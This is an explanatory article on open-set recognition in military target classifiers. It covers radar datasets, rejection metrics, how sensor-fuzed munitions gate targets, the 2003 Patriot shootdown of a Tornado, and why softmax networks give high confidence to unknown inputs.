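# Open-set recognition and confidence calibration in neural target classifiers

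## Target recognition and the problem of unknown objects

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds and identifies objects of military interest in data from sensors such as cameras, infrared imagers and radar. Much of the published research concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received by a moving platform into an image and works at night and in bad weather. Over roughly the past decade, neural networks have become the main method for identifying the objects. Most of these networks are closed-set classifiers, which can only assign an object to one of the classes in their training data. Their last stage, a function called softmax, gives the known classes probabilities that add up to one, leaving no probability for "none of these". A network trained on ten types of vehicle will therefore classify an eleventh type as one of the ten, often with high confidence.

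Open-set recognition means naming known classes correctly while rejecting objects of unknown classes. It matters most when a weapon acts on the result. Some weapons carry a signature seeker, a sensor that accepts an object only if its measurements meet a defined description of the target, and can therefore reject an object without firing. A closed-set network assigns every object to a known class, so it needs an added way to reject unknown ones. Much of the research on open-set automatic target recognition (ATR) aims to find one that works.

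### From scene to name

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classical design to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed in 1993. The first stage, prescreening, quickly scans a large scene and discards regions that plainly contain no targets. The discrimination stage examines the remaining regions more closely and removes false alarms caused by natural clutter. The classification stage then assigns a type to each region that remains. Many researchers now combine the first two stages and call them detection.

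*The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a set of test tools that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in August 2003. One radar scene may cover a square kilometre or more, and the prescreener cuts from it small crops, called image chips, of perhaps a few hundred square metres each. The paper reports that an ordinary prescreener, run over 100 scenes of pure clutter, still produced 1,160 target-like chips. Of these, 345 showed small buildings, vehicles and other isolated man-made objects, and another 310 showed trees, rocks and the like. In a working system, discrimination will remove many such chips but not all, and a closed-set classifier will give each remaining chip the name of a military vehicle.

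### What the library leaves out

The target library is the set of classes, templates or signatures that a recogniser uses to identify targets. Sandia, a US national laboratory, describes one on-board radar identifier with a library of 34 military ground vehicles, a demonstration list chosen so that it could stay unclassified. Sandia simulates all the training data from computer models, which makes new entries easy to add.

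A battlefield also contains civilian traffic, clutter that the detector fails to reject, and military types missing from the classifier's library because they are new, belong to a third party or were never measured. Civilian vehicles alone are too varied to list completely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) set out in *ATRNet-STAR* to cover most civilian categories and ended with 40 types in 21 subclasses, but they still had to label stray vehicles in their scenes as "other". A larger library reduces the number of unknown objects but never eliminates them. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) states more generally that anticipating every unknown object and training on it is prohibitive.

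Libraries can also be incomplete for the targets they contain. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) pointed out in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a recogniser built on measured signatures is limited to the scenarios in its reference database. A tank may be in the library but appear at an angle or in a state that no one recorded.

### A new vehicle, or a known one that looks new

Both kinds of gap produce out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data. Semantic shift occurs when an object belongs to a new class, such as a ZIL-131 truck when the library contains the T-72 tank but no trucks. Covariate shift occurs when a known class appears under new conditions. For example, a T-72 may carry fuel barrels and reactive armour that the training images lacked, or be seen from a steeper angle.

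The system should reject the truck but still identify the tank. A method that only measures how unusual an image is may reject both, and its designers will not notice the error if they test it only on the truck.

Whether an unfamiliar target is a covariate shift or a new class depends on how researchers define the library's classes. The public MSTAR radar data, described below, include eleven individual T-72s of several versions. An unseen version is a covariate shift if the library has one entry for "T-72", and a new class if it has an entry for each version. Either choice is valid, but a rejection figure means little unless the reader knows which one the researchers made.

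### Naming, rejecting, and knowing when one is wrong

Naming a known class is ordinary classification, such as deciding whether a tank is a T-72 or a T-62. Rejecting an unknown class means deciding whether the object belongs to the library at all, and a system could do this well even if it couldn't tell two tanks apart. A third task is predicting one's own errors. If the object is familiar but the image is poor, the system should report that its answer is doubtful. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, bears on this third task.

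Rejecting unknown objects is a different task from predicting errors, although people often conflate the two by treating low confidence as a sign of an unknown object. Mahdavi and Carvalho explain why this fails. Classifiers with a classical reject option decline inputs in the ambiguous region between two known classes, which protects against confusing a T-62 with a T-72. But an object of a new class need not lie in such a region. If a classifier separates classes with a boundary and uses distance from that boundary as confidence, an object unlike any of the training data can lie far from the boundary and be misclassified with very high confidence.

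*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), a study with the US Army Research Laboratory, tests two tasks separately. In what it calls open-set identification, the system only has to label each object as known or unknown. In open-set classification, it must give each object either its correct known class or the label "unknown", so five known classes make a six-way problem. Classification is harder, and a good result on identification does not guarantee a good result on classification.

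### The measures

Nearly every rejection method gives each object *x* a score *s(x)*, which is higher for objects that seem known. The system accepts the object if the score reaches a threshold τ and labels it "unknown" otherwise.

- Accuracy on known classes is the share of known objects that receive the right name. Researchers usually compute it with no rejection at all.
- The false acceptance rate at τ is the share of unknown objects with *s(x)* ≥ τ. Some papers call it the false alarm rate, which can mislead, because in radar detection a false alarm is any non-target taken for a target, bare clutter included.
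- AUROC is the probability that a random known object scores higher than a random unknown one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.
- False acceptance at a fixed acceptance of knowns is the false acceptance rate at the threshold that keeps a chosen share of known objects, commonly 90% or 95%.

Suppose ten known vehicles score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.45, and five unknown ones score 0.96, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. If the threshold is lowered, the classifier accepts more vehicles of both kinds.

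| Threshold | Known vehicles accepted | Unknown vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.80 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.71 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.45 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the middle column on the vertical axis against the last column on the horizontal axis, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC also equals the fraction of pairs of one known and one unknown vehicle in which the known vehicle scores higher. There are 50 such pairs. The unknown at 0.96 scores below three of the knowns, the one at 0.75 below eight, the one at 0.60 below nine, and the last two below all ten. The known vehicle therefore scores higher in 40 pairs, so AUROC is 40/50 = 0.80.

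With an AUROC of 0.80, the classifier still accepts 40% of unknown objects at the 0.71 threshold, which keeps 90% of real targets. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use, whereas a fielded system runs at one. The false acceptance rate also doesn't give the share of acceptances that are wrong, because that share depends on how many unknown objects are present. In a scene with 10 targets and 100 unknown vehicles, the same threshold would yield 9 correct acceptances and 40 false ones.

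How the threshold was chosen also matters. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which addresses the related problem of recognising radio transmitters, distinguishes two figures that are easy to confuse. False acceptance at 90% uses a threshold chosen after seeing the scores of the known test objects. The deployed rate uses a threshold fixed beforehand on validation data, possibly from other conditions. Only the deployed rate corresponds to what an operator would experience, because in the field the threshold has to be set before any test scores are available.

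Researchers disagree about whether to fix a threshold when comparing methods. *SmoothOperator* (2026) omits open-set accuracy, which depends on a threshold, on the grounds that setting the threshold requires a validation set and that the threshold has no tie to the real boundary between known and unknown classes. That is a fair reason to prefer AUROC when ranking scores. But someone has to set a threshold for a weapon, which is a reason to measure accuracy at that threshold.

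None of the rejection measures reflects whether the system names an accepted object correctly. If it accepts a known T-62 but labels it a T-72, the mislabeling doesn't worsen the false acceptance rate or AUROC. Some researchers therefore plot a second curve, in which a known object counts as a success only if the system accepts it and names it correctly.

### The public data

Almost all the open evidence on rejection in ATR comes from a handful of data sets, and four of them recur.

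| Data set | Sensor | Classes | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Airborne radar | 10 military ground vehicles | 14,557 images |
| SAMPLE | Measured and simulated radar | 10 military ground vehicles | 1,345 public pairs |
| ATRNet-STAR | Drone-borne radar | 40 civilian vehicle types | 194,324 images, in two versions of each view |
| DSIAC | Infrared and visible cameras | People, military and civilian vehicles | 185 gigabytes |

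The **MSTAR** (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) data were collected near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The ten vehicles are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four lighter armoured vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), the 2S1 self-propelled gun, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The usual total is 14,557 image chips, but Wise and colleagues count 17,096 because they include an artificial test object called "slicy". The images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

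In the standard test, researchers train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the radar beam's angle below the horizontal) and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. Liu and colleagues put current accuracy near 99%. That figure deserves less weight than it usually gets, because the training and test sets contain the same individual vehicles. Comparing the image counts with Wise and colleagues' table of serial numbers shows the overlap: three vehicles each for the BMP-2 and T-72, and one for each of the other eight classes. A network that scores 99% has therefore recognised particular vehicles after a two-degree change in viewing angle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) confirmed that the ground around the vehicles also helps networks recognise them. The split also varies between papers. The class counts in *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced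 Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) add up to 2,747 training and 2,426 test images, which leaves out the extra BMP-2s and T-72s.

More than half of SAR ATR studies still rely on MSTAR, by Liu and colleagues' count. The main reason is cost, since every new image of this kind requires a flight.

The **SAMPLE** dataset is a response to that cost. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how its makers adjusted hatches and other moving parts on computer models from the MSTAR programme to match photographs from the original collection. They then simulated a radar image to pair with each measured one. Five of its classes are also in the standard MSTAR ten; the others are the American M1, M2, M35, M60 and M548. Even with this matching, networks trained only on the simulated images are much less accurate on the measured ones.

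The SAMPLE dataset pairs measured images of vehicles with simulated ones. It is relevant to rejecting unknown objects because an army often cannot measure an opponent's vehicle and has to simulate it. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) lists 806 public pairs for training and 539 for testing, all seen from headings between 10° and 80°, and considers models unlikely to match vehicles as closely in operations as they do in SAMPLE. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio (2023) added the rest of the public MSTAR data to SAMPLE as outliers and target variants in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, so that researchers could test classifiers against what the paper calls "out-of-library confusers".

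**ATRNet-STAR** is the newest of the four. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology prepared it between April 2023 and October 2024, using a drone-borne radar in two frequency bands at four depression angles. The five scenes are city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, though woodland and bare soil contain only 11 of the 40 vehicle types. Vehicles sit off-centre in the images, and trees and buildings partly hide some of them. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this includes every view twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so it should be halved for most purposes. He finds 97,375 chips in the version he used.

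The set contains no military vehicles. To use its cars and buses as unknowns for a military library, a researcher would have to combine it with MSTAR, and the radar, resolution and terrain would then change along with the class. A network might get an excellent score by rejecting every civilian car simply because the images came from another radar.

The US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate collected the fourth set, which researchers name after its distributor, the US defence information centre DSIAC. It contains mid-wave infrared and visible imagery of people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles at many ranges and angles. Safaei and colleagues used eight of its vehicle classes, including a pickup and a sport vehicle, at ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 metres. It is the only one of the four sets with images of both civilian and military vehicles taken by the same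 cameras.

### The withheld-class test

None of these datasets includes true unknowns, so researchers simulate them by training the network on some classes and introducing the others only at the test. Safaei and colleagues randomly chose five of their eight classes as known and treated the other three as unknown, then repeated the draw. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) uses six MSTAR classes as known and four as unknown. It also simulates unknowns during training by treating two of the six known classes as unknown in each round.

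Known and unknown vehicles are recorded by the same sensor in similar surroundings, so a method that separates them is probably responding to the vehicle rather than to a change of camera. The test usefully isolates semantic shift, but it does not measure how a method performs when the sensor or surroundings also change.

Results also depend on which classes the researchers hold back, so a single figure from one split is weak evidence. A T-62 resembles a T-72 much more than a bulldozer does, and a split that withholds the bulldozer will probably make any method look better than it is. There are 210 ways to withhold four classes from ten, and 56 ways to withhold three from eight. Safaei and colleagues tried three splits, and for some methods the standard deviation of AUROC was about ten points, which is larger than the gap between many competing methods.

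The unknowns in these tests are a few vehicle types chosen and recorded by the same organisation that recorded the known ones, often as neat crops. Safaei and colleagues cut out each vehicle using the true bounding box supplied with the data, which assumes perfect detection. The 2003 AdaptSAPS tools offered a more varied mixture, but tested only whether a chip held a target, not which one. In the hardest of their predefined missions, 40% of the chips show targets, 30% confusers (the truck, the bulldozer and the slicy object), and 30% man-made clutter such as small buildings. A withheld-class test on cropped vehicles contains none of that clutter, so its false acceptance rate applies only to unfamiliar vehicles.

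## How a signature seeker decides whether to fire

A signature seeker uses a stored description of its target instead of choosing from a list of classes as a closed-set network does. Its sensor measures whatever is in view, recording for example its heat, its height or the strength of its radar echo. A processor compares these measurements with the description, and the weapon fires if the fit meets a threshold. Otherwise, the search continues.

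The simplest kind of description, called a gate, sets a lower and an upper limit for each measurement. If the measurements are *m*₁ to *m*ₖ, the seeker accepts an object only when *aᵢ* ≤ *mᵢ* ≤ *bᵢ* for every *i*. The limits enclose a box in the space of possible measurements, and the seeker rejects any object whose measurements fall outside it, including objects the designers never thought of.

If the box is too narrow, the seeker rejects real targets that are colder or better hidden than expected, and if it is too wide, the seeker accepts objects that aren't targets. For example, a height gate of two to three metres would accept most tanks but also many delivery vans.

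### Heat and radio waves together

Sensor-fuzed submunitions, a well-documented example, are small warheads that a shell, rocket or bomb releases over an area, each searching for a single vehicle. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, describes the German SMArt 155, an artillery shell that releases two of them. Each one rotates as it descends by parachute, so its sensors sweep the ground in a shrinking spiral within an area of 35,000 square metres. An infrared sensor measures heat, and a radar and a radiometer work at millimetre wavelengths. The radar transmits a signal and detects its echo, while the radiometer only receives natural radiation.

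According to Defense Update's *SMArt Sensor-Fuzed Amunition for 155mm guns*, a trade-press description, the warhead fires only after both the infrared and the millimetre-wave sensor indicate a target. If the sensors find no target before the submunition reaches a set height, it self-destructs.

The two kinds of sensor are combined because they respond to different physical properties. A rock that has been in the sun all day may be as warm as a vehicle, but it reflects radar poorly. A sheet of metal on the ground reflects radar strongly and looks cold to a radiometer because it mirrors the cold sky, but it gives off no engine heat. A tank that has recently been running is both warm and metallic. In *IR & MMW Sensor Fusion For Precision Guided Munitions*, Hoschette and Seashore (1988) were already considering whether the two sensors should sit side by side or share one aperture. The choice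 matters because a combined test is only meaningful if both sensors are pointed at the same object.

The first version of the Swedish-French BONUS shell had only infrared sensors, and the Mk II added a laser that measures an object's profile. Citing the manufacturer, Jenzen-Jones reports that the Mk II classifies an object as a non-target if its profile is too high, too low or too wide, or if its infrared signal falls outside the programmed range.

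Manufacturers say much more about how such gates work than about how often they go wrong. Some official test results exist for SADARM, an American shell whose submunitions carry infrared and millimetre-wave sensors like those of SMArt. DOT&E's *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office for fiscal year 1998, covers two sets of trials. In controlled firings at 15 kilometres in 1997, a working submunition over the target could find and destroy vehicles despite realistic countermeasures; the tests included nets, earth banks and foliage. In August 1998, soldiers fired 120 rounds from 19.4 kilometres under more realistic conditions. The system fell short of the required number of kills, and the office judged it not effective. The office was still assessing how much submunition reliability at long range (0.44 against a requirement of 0.80), countermeasures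 and wind had contributed to the shortfall.

These results measure hits on real targets. DOT&E describes arrays of military vehicles but gives no figure for how often a submunition fired at anything else. The combat record doesn't provide one either. Jenzen-Jones reports that the US Army fired 108 SADARM rounds in Iraq in 2003 and counted 48 vehicle kills. Each round carries two submunitions, which leaves 168 of the 216 without a kill. Those 168 may have found no target and correctly destroyed themselves, or they may have missed, failed or fired at the wrong thing, so a false acceptance rate can't be calculated from these totals.

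### A library of radar transmissions

An anti-radiation missile homes on the transmissions of a radar, usually one in an air-defence system. Its seeker receives pulses and measures properties such as their carrier frequency, their length and the interval between them. Several radars may be transmitting at once, so the processor first sorts the pulses into separate trains. It then compares each train with an emitter library, which holds the expected range of each property for each type of radar. The processor does not treat a train as a target if it fits no entry in the library.

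Governments keep the real entries secret, so this example is invented. The entry covers frequencies of 9.3 to 9.5 gigahertz, pulses of 0.2 to 1 microsecond and intervals between pulses of 500 to 1,500 microseconds. The seeker would ignore a weather radar at 5.6 gigahertz because its frequency is out of range, but many ships' navigation radars would match all three ranges. The designers could narrow the ranges, but a military radar can change its frequency and pulse pattern, and a narrow entry would miss any mode that nobody had recorded. Such a change in the signal is covariate shift, even though this seeker has no neural network.

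Ownership is a separate difficulty because two armies may operate the same model of radar. Comparing pulses with a library of pulse properties can identify the model, but not which army is operating it.

### Matching against a template

Heat and pulse length are single numbers. To compare whole images, a recogniser can store a picture of the target, called a template, and measure how closely a new image resembles it. The usual measure is normalised correlation. For an image with pixel values *xᵢ* and a template with values *tᵢ*, whose averages are x̄ and t̄, it is

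*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)(*tᵢ* − t̄) / √[ Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)² · Σ(*tᵢ* − t̄)² ]

The numerator is large when the image is bright where the template is bright and dark where the template is dark. The denominator divides out overall contrast, so *r* lies between −1 and 1. A perfect match in pattern scores 1 even if the whole image is twice as bright as the template.

In a simplified example with four-pixel templates, A is (2, 8, 8, 2) and B is (2, 2, 8, 8). Subtracting the average of 5 turns A into (−3, 3, 3, −3). A new image of vehicle A, taken with the sensor set brighter, has pixel values (10, 21, 23, 10). Subtracting its average of 16 gives (−6, 5, 7, −6). Multiplying the two results pixel by pixel and adding the products gives 18 + 15 + 21 + 18 = 72. The denominator is the square root of the product of their sums of squares, √(146 × 36), or about 72.5, so *r* is 0.99. The table gives the result for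 this image and two others, with the threshold at 0.8.

| Object | Pixels | *r* with A | *r* with B | Nearest template | Answer with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 10, 21, 23, 10 | 0.99 | 0.08 | A | A |
| Unfamiliar object | 3, 7, 4, 6 | 0.32 | 0.00 | A | No match |
| Civilian truck of similar shape | 4, 9, 10, 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | A | A |

The second row matters most for the comparison with neural networks. The unfamiliar object resembles neither template, but it resembles A slightly more than B, so a matcher that simply picks the nearest template will call it A. Such a matcher is closed-set in the same sense as a neural network, even though it has learned nothing and an engineer could check every number in it by hand. It can return "no match" only if it has a threshold. The third row shows the limit of the threshold. The truck has the right pattern of light and dark, so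 any threshold that accepts most images of vehicle A will also accept the truck.

A vehicle looks different from every side, so a seeker needs many templates to recognise it. With one template for every five degrees of heading, a library needs 72 for each vehicle and 720 for ten vehicles. Each added template gives a non-target another chance to match. If each template independently had a 0.1% probability of accepting a given non-target, the chance of at least one match would be 7% with 72 templates and 51% with 720. The true figures would be lower because neighbouring templates are similar and tend to match the same non-targets, but they would still rise as the library grows. Designers who add templates therefore usually have to raise the match threshold, which makes the seeker miss some real targets.

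One way to use fewer templates is to compute a single filter from many example images. The patent *Synthetic discriminant function automatic target recognition system augmented by LADAR* applies this approach to infrared imagery combined with laser radar data. The laser radar's range readings describe the object's surface geometry, and its intensity readings give information about the material. In a basic synthetic discriminant function, a computer solves for a filter that gives a chosen output, say 1, on every example view of the target. The recogniser then correlates a new image with the filter and checks whether the output is high enough.

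This blurs the line between signature matching and machine learning, because a computer derives the filter from examples, as it does the weights of a network. The recogniser can still reject an input. The ability to return "no match" therefore comes from having a description of the target and a minimum standard of fit, whether or not learning is involved. A learned yes-or-no check for each class could provide the same ability.

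### Three tests in a row

Designers combine tests because false acceptances can fall very quickly. Imagine a seeker that checks heat, then radar echo, then height, and fires only if an object passes all three. Suppose that each test by itself accepts 10% of non-targets. The chance that a non-target passes all three is

P(heat) × P(radar, given heat) × P(height, given heat and radar).

If the errors are independent, a non-target that passes one test is no more likely to pass the next. Each factor is then 0.1, and the product is 0.001. Out of 1,000 non-targets, 100 pass the heat test, 10 of those pass the radar test, and one of those passes the height test.

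Now suppose that 50 of the same 1,000 objects are civilian vehicles with their engines running, and the other 950 are things like rocks, sheds and puddles. A running vehicle is warm, metallic and about the right height, so it has a 90% chance of passing each test. Each of the other objects has about a 5.8% chance. Each test alone still accepts 10% of the objects (45 vehicles and 55 others), but the combined result is very different.

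| Non-targets remaining, out of 1,000 | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| After the heat test | 100 | 100 |
| After the radar test | 10 | 44 |
| After the height test | 1 | 37 |

The combined false acceptance rate is now about 3.7%, roughly 37 times the earlier rate, and nearly all the objects that pass all three tests are civilian vehicles. The third test rejects few additional objects, because a hot, metallic object is usually a vehicle and so usually the right height. In the extreme case, where the same 100 objects pass every test, the second and third tests reject nothing more and the rate stays at 10%.

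Measuring each test separately would not distinguish the two cases, because the individual error rates are the same in both. The designers would have to run all three tests on the same objects, including civilian vehicles. A trial in empty terrain, with only rocks and bushes as false targets, would make the errors look more independent than they are.

The tests also reject some real targets. If each test passes 95% of tanks and the errors are independent, all three together pass 0.95³, or about 86%. Correlated errors reduce this loss, and the seeker accepts up to 95% if the same tanks fail every test.

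A small difference in the false acceptance rate matters because a munition may examine many objects before it fires. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, by Kish, Jacques and Pachter, studies where to set the threshold for a munition that searches for targets among false ones. It models the false targets as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random with a known average density. The same assumption allows a rough estimate of how much correlated errors raise the chance of a false attack. At an invented density of 100 non-targets per square kilometre, a search area of 35,000 square metres contains 3.5 of them on average. If no real target is present, the chance that the munition fires is 1 − e^(−3.5*q*), where *q* is the combined false acceptance rate. This is about 0.35% with independent errors and 12% with the correlated ones. Open desert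 or a town would give very different numbers, but the ratio between the two results would remain large in most places.

### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the measurements fit the description. Whether the object is a lawful target, or even a military one, depends on facts that the sensor may not be able to measure. An army truck and its civilian version can have the same engine, height and metal body. A description based on those features will fit both trucks, and no threshold on those measurements will separate them.

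This concern applies to weapons in service. Jenzen-Jones writes that recent sensor-fuzed munitions are better at distinguishing military from civilian vehicles, but that most existing ones have only a limited ability to do so. He does not quantify "limited", and he relies on a 2009 publication from a humanitarian demining centre, so the judgement may be out of date for the newest models.

Designers may also choose a wide description deliberately. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an aircraft bomb that releases 40 small warheads with infrared and laser sensors. An audit by the Pentagon's Inspector General lists trucks and support equipment, as well as tanks, among the weapon's intended targets. A description loose enough to accept a military truck will probably accept many civilian trucks too. If the seeker fires on a civilian truck for that reason, it has worked as designed, and any error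 lies in the choice of description or in the decision to use the weapon where civilian trucks were present.

Some of these errors do not show up in testing. Engineers can verify that a seeker accepts everything inside its limits and nothing outside them, but a seeker that passes this test can still accept objects that are not targets. To confirm that only targets fall within the limits, engineers would have to survey everything else the seeker might encounter, and that survey can never be complete.

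### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, using programmed criteria of the kind this section has described. The official inquiry examined how those criteria failed. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system, and its crew, rather than a seeker, decided to launch.

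The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the inquiry's findings. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the characteristics Patriot analysed. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began its descent towards the airfield.

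The system could classify a target as something other than an anti-radiation missile, but it misclassified a jet coming in to land because its criteria for such missiles were wide enough to include one. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame, but he named the wide criteria as one of several contributory factors. The published inquiry is a summary for non-specialists (Ministry of Defence, *Military aircraft accident summary*) and gives no numerical limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how many other aircraft would have met the criteria.

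An IFF reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have ruled out the classification, but the Tornado sent none. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Such a rule treats the lack of a reply as evidence of a hostile missile, even though a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would also fail to reply.

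The safeguards were also less independent than they looked. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring unit. The Ministry of Defence reports that this may have made it harder to obtain the missing codes. It also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The missing equipment may therefore have weakened two separate checks, just as a civilian truck can pass the checks of several sensors because it has a running engine and a metal body.

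The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but included little on how to identify false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been a further test, but it could have killed the crew if the object had been a missile.

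The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Such criteria would have made a descending jet less likely to fit them. They would also have made the battery's safety depend on the quality of the intelligence about Iraqi missiles, because a type the analysts had missed could have failed to match them and reached the battery unrecognised.

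## Why a closed-set network names every input

Unlike a signature seeker, a closed-set network cannot return "no match", because its final calculation always produces a class and a probability.

### From image to probabilities

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums. The most common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. By the second-to-last layer, the image has become a list of perhaps a hundred or a thousand numbers called features.

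The last layer turns the features into logits, the raw scores for each known class. If *f* is the list of features, the logit for class *k* is

*zₖ* = *wₖ* · *f* + *bₖ*

where *wₖ* is a list of weights for that class and *bₖ* is a constant. Softmax then converts the logits for all *K* classes into probabilities:

*pₖ* = e^(*zₖ*) / [e^(*z₁*) + e^(*z₂*) + … + e^(*z_K*)]

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by their total makes the probabilities add up to one. The total includes only the known classes, so if the features lower the probability of one vehicle, the combined probability of the others must rise by the same amount.

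Suppose a network has three known vehicles in its library. The table gives invented logits for three objects.

| Object | Logits | Total of exponentials | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle, clear image | 9, 2, 1 | 8,113 | 0.999 |
| Unknown vehicle | 4, −1, −2 | 55 | 0.991 |
| Known vehicle that resembles another | 9, 5, 1 | 8,254 | 0.982 |

The unknown vehicle fits the first class much less well than the clear known one, with a logit of 4 instead of 9, and the sum of its exponentials is about 150 times smaller. Softmax divides each exponential by that sum, so only the gaps between the logits affect the result. The gaps are 7 and 8 for the known vehicle and 5 and 6 for the unknown one, and both pairs give the first class a probability above 0.99. Subtracting 100 from every logit would not change the probabilities, so an object with logits of −91, −98 and −99 would get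 the same 0.999 as the known vehicle.

A threshold of 0.995 would separate the first two objects, but it would also reject the third, which is a real target. Any threshold low enough to accept the third object also accepts the unknown one. A threshold on the highest logit (9, 4 and 9 for the three objects) would separate the targets from the unknown object, which is why some rejection methods use logits instead.

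### What training does to confidence

Researchers usually train these networks by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when *p* is 0.9, 0.010 when it is 0.99 and 0.001 when it is 0.999. It never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the gaps between logits even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

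Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tracked this process in a small network learning six classes of everyday photographs. During training, the weights in the last layer grew and the feature vectors of known objects became longer, despite weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Without the constants *bₖ*, doubling a feature vector doubles every logit and the gaps between them, which raises the confidence without changing the predicted class.

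Some designers push confidence up further. Safaei and colleagues trained their infrared and visible-light classifier with a second loss term that falls as the probabilities for known vehicles become more concentrated on one class.

The total loss is a sum over the training images, all of which show known classes. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every training image have the same loss, even if one gives a bus a 40% chance of being a truck and the other gives it 99%. The probability for the bus is a by-product of the features the network learned in order to separate the known vehicles.

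In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this their main argument against using such networks to detect unknown objects. A network that has learned only to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog has the features that distinguish trucks from cars. In one experiment, they trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', because the network had never been trained to tell the two apart. A score based on distance between features separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Logits are calculated from the features, so they cannot restore a distinction that the features have lost.

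Three classes is very few, and a network trained to separate more may learn more useful features, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They trained a simple linear classifier on the networks' features for both known and unknown objects, an advantage that no fielded system would have. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the more difficult unknown objects from the known ones. A more complex classifier might have done better, but the result suggests that the problem lies partly in the features and not only in the softmax step.

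### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a network's confidence can become arbitrarily high far from its training data. For almost any input *x*, if every number in *x* is multiplied by α, the probability of some class approaches one as α grows.

The proof relies on the structure of ReLU networks, in which each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no ReLU switches state, the network is a linear formula plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, each with its own formula. As α grows, the input moves outward in a straight line and can cross only a finite number of boundaries, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, each logit changes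 at a constant rate, and the one with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a steadily growing margin.

For example, suppose the logits in the outermost region are 0.6α, 0.5α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. At α = 10 they are 6, 6 and 3, and the first two classes each get a probability of 0.49. At α = 50 the logits are 30, 26 and 7, and the first class gets 0.98. At α = 100 its probability is 0.9999. The first logit has a slightly larger slope than the second, so the gap between them grows with α, even though the input does not look more like the first class in any useful sense.

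The theorem requires a network that uses ReLU or a close variant, although the network may also include the usual convolutional, pooling and residual layers. Inputs must be able to grow without limit, and no two classes may have identical slopes within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest slope.

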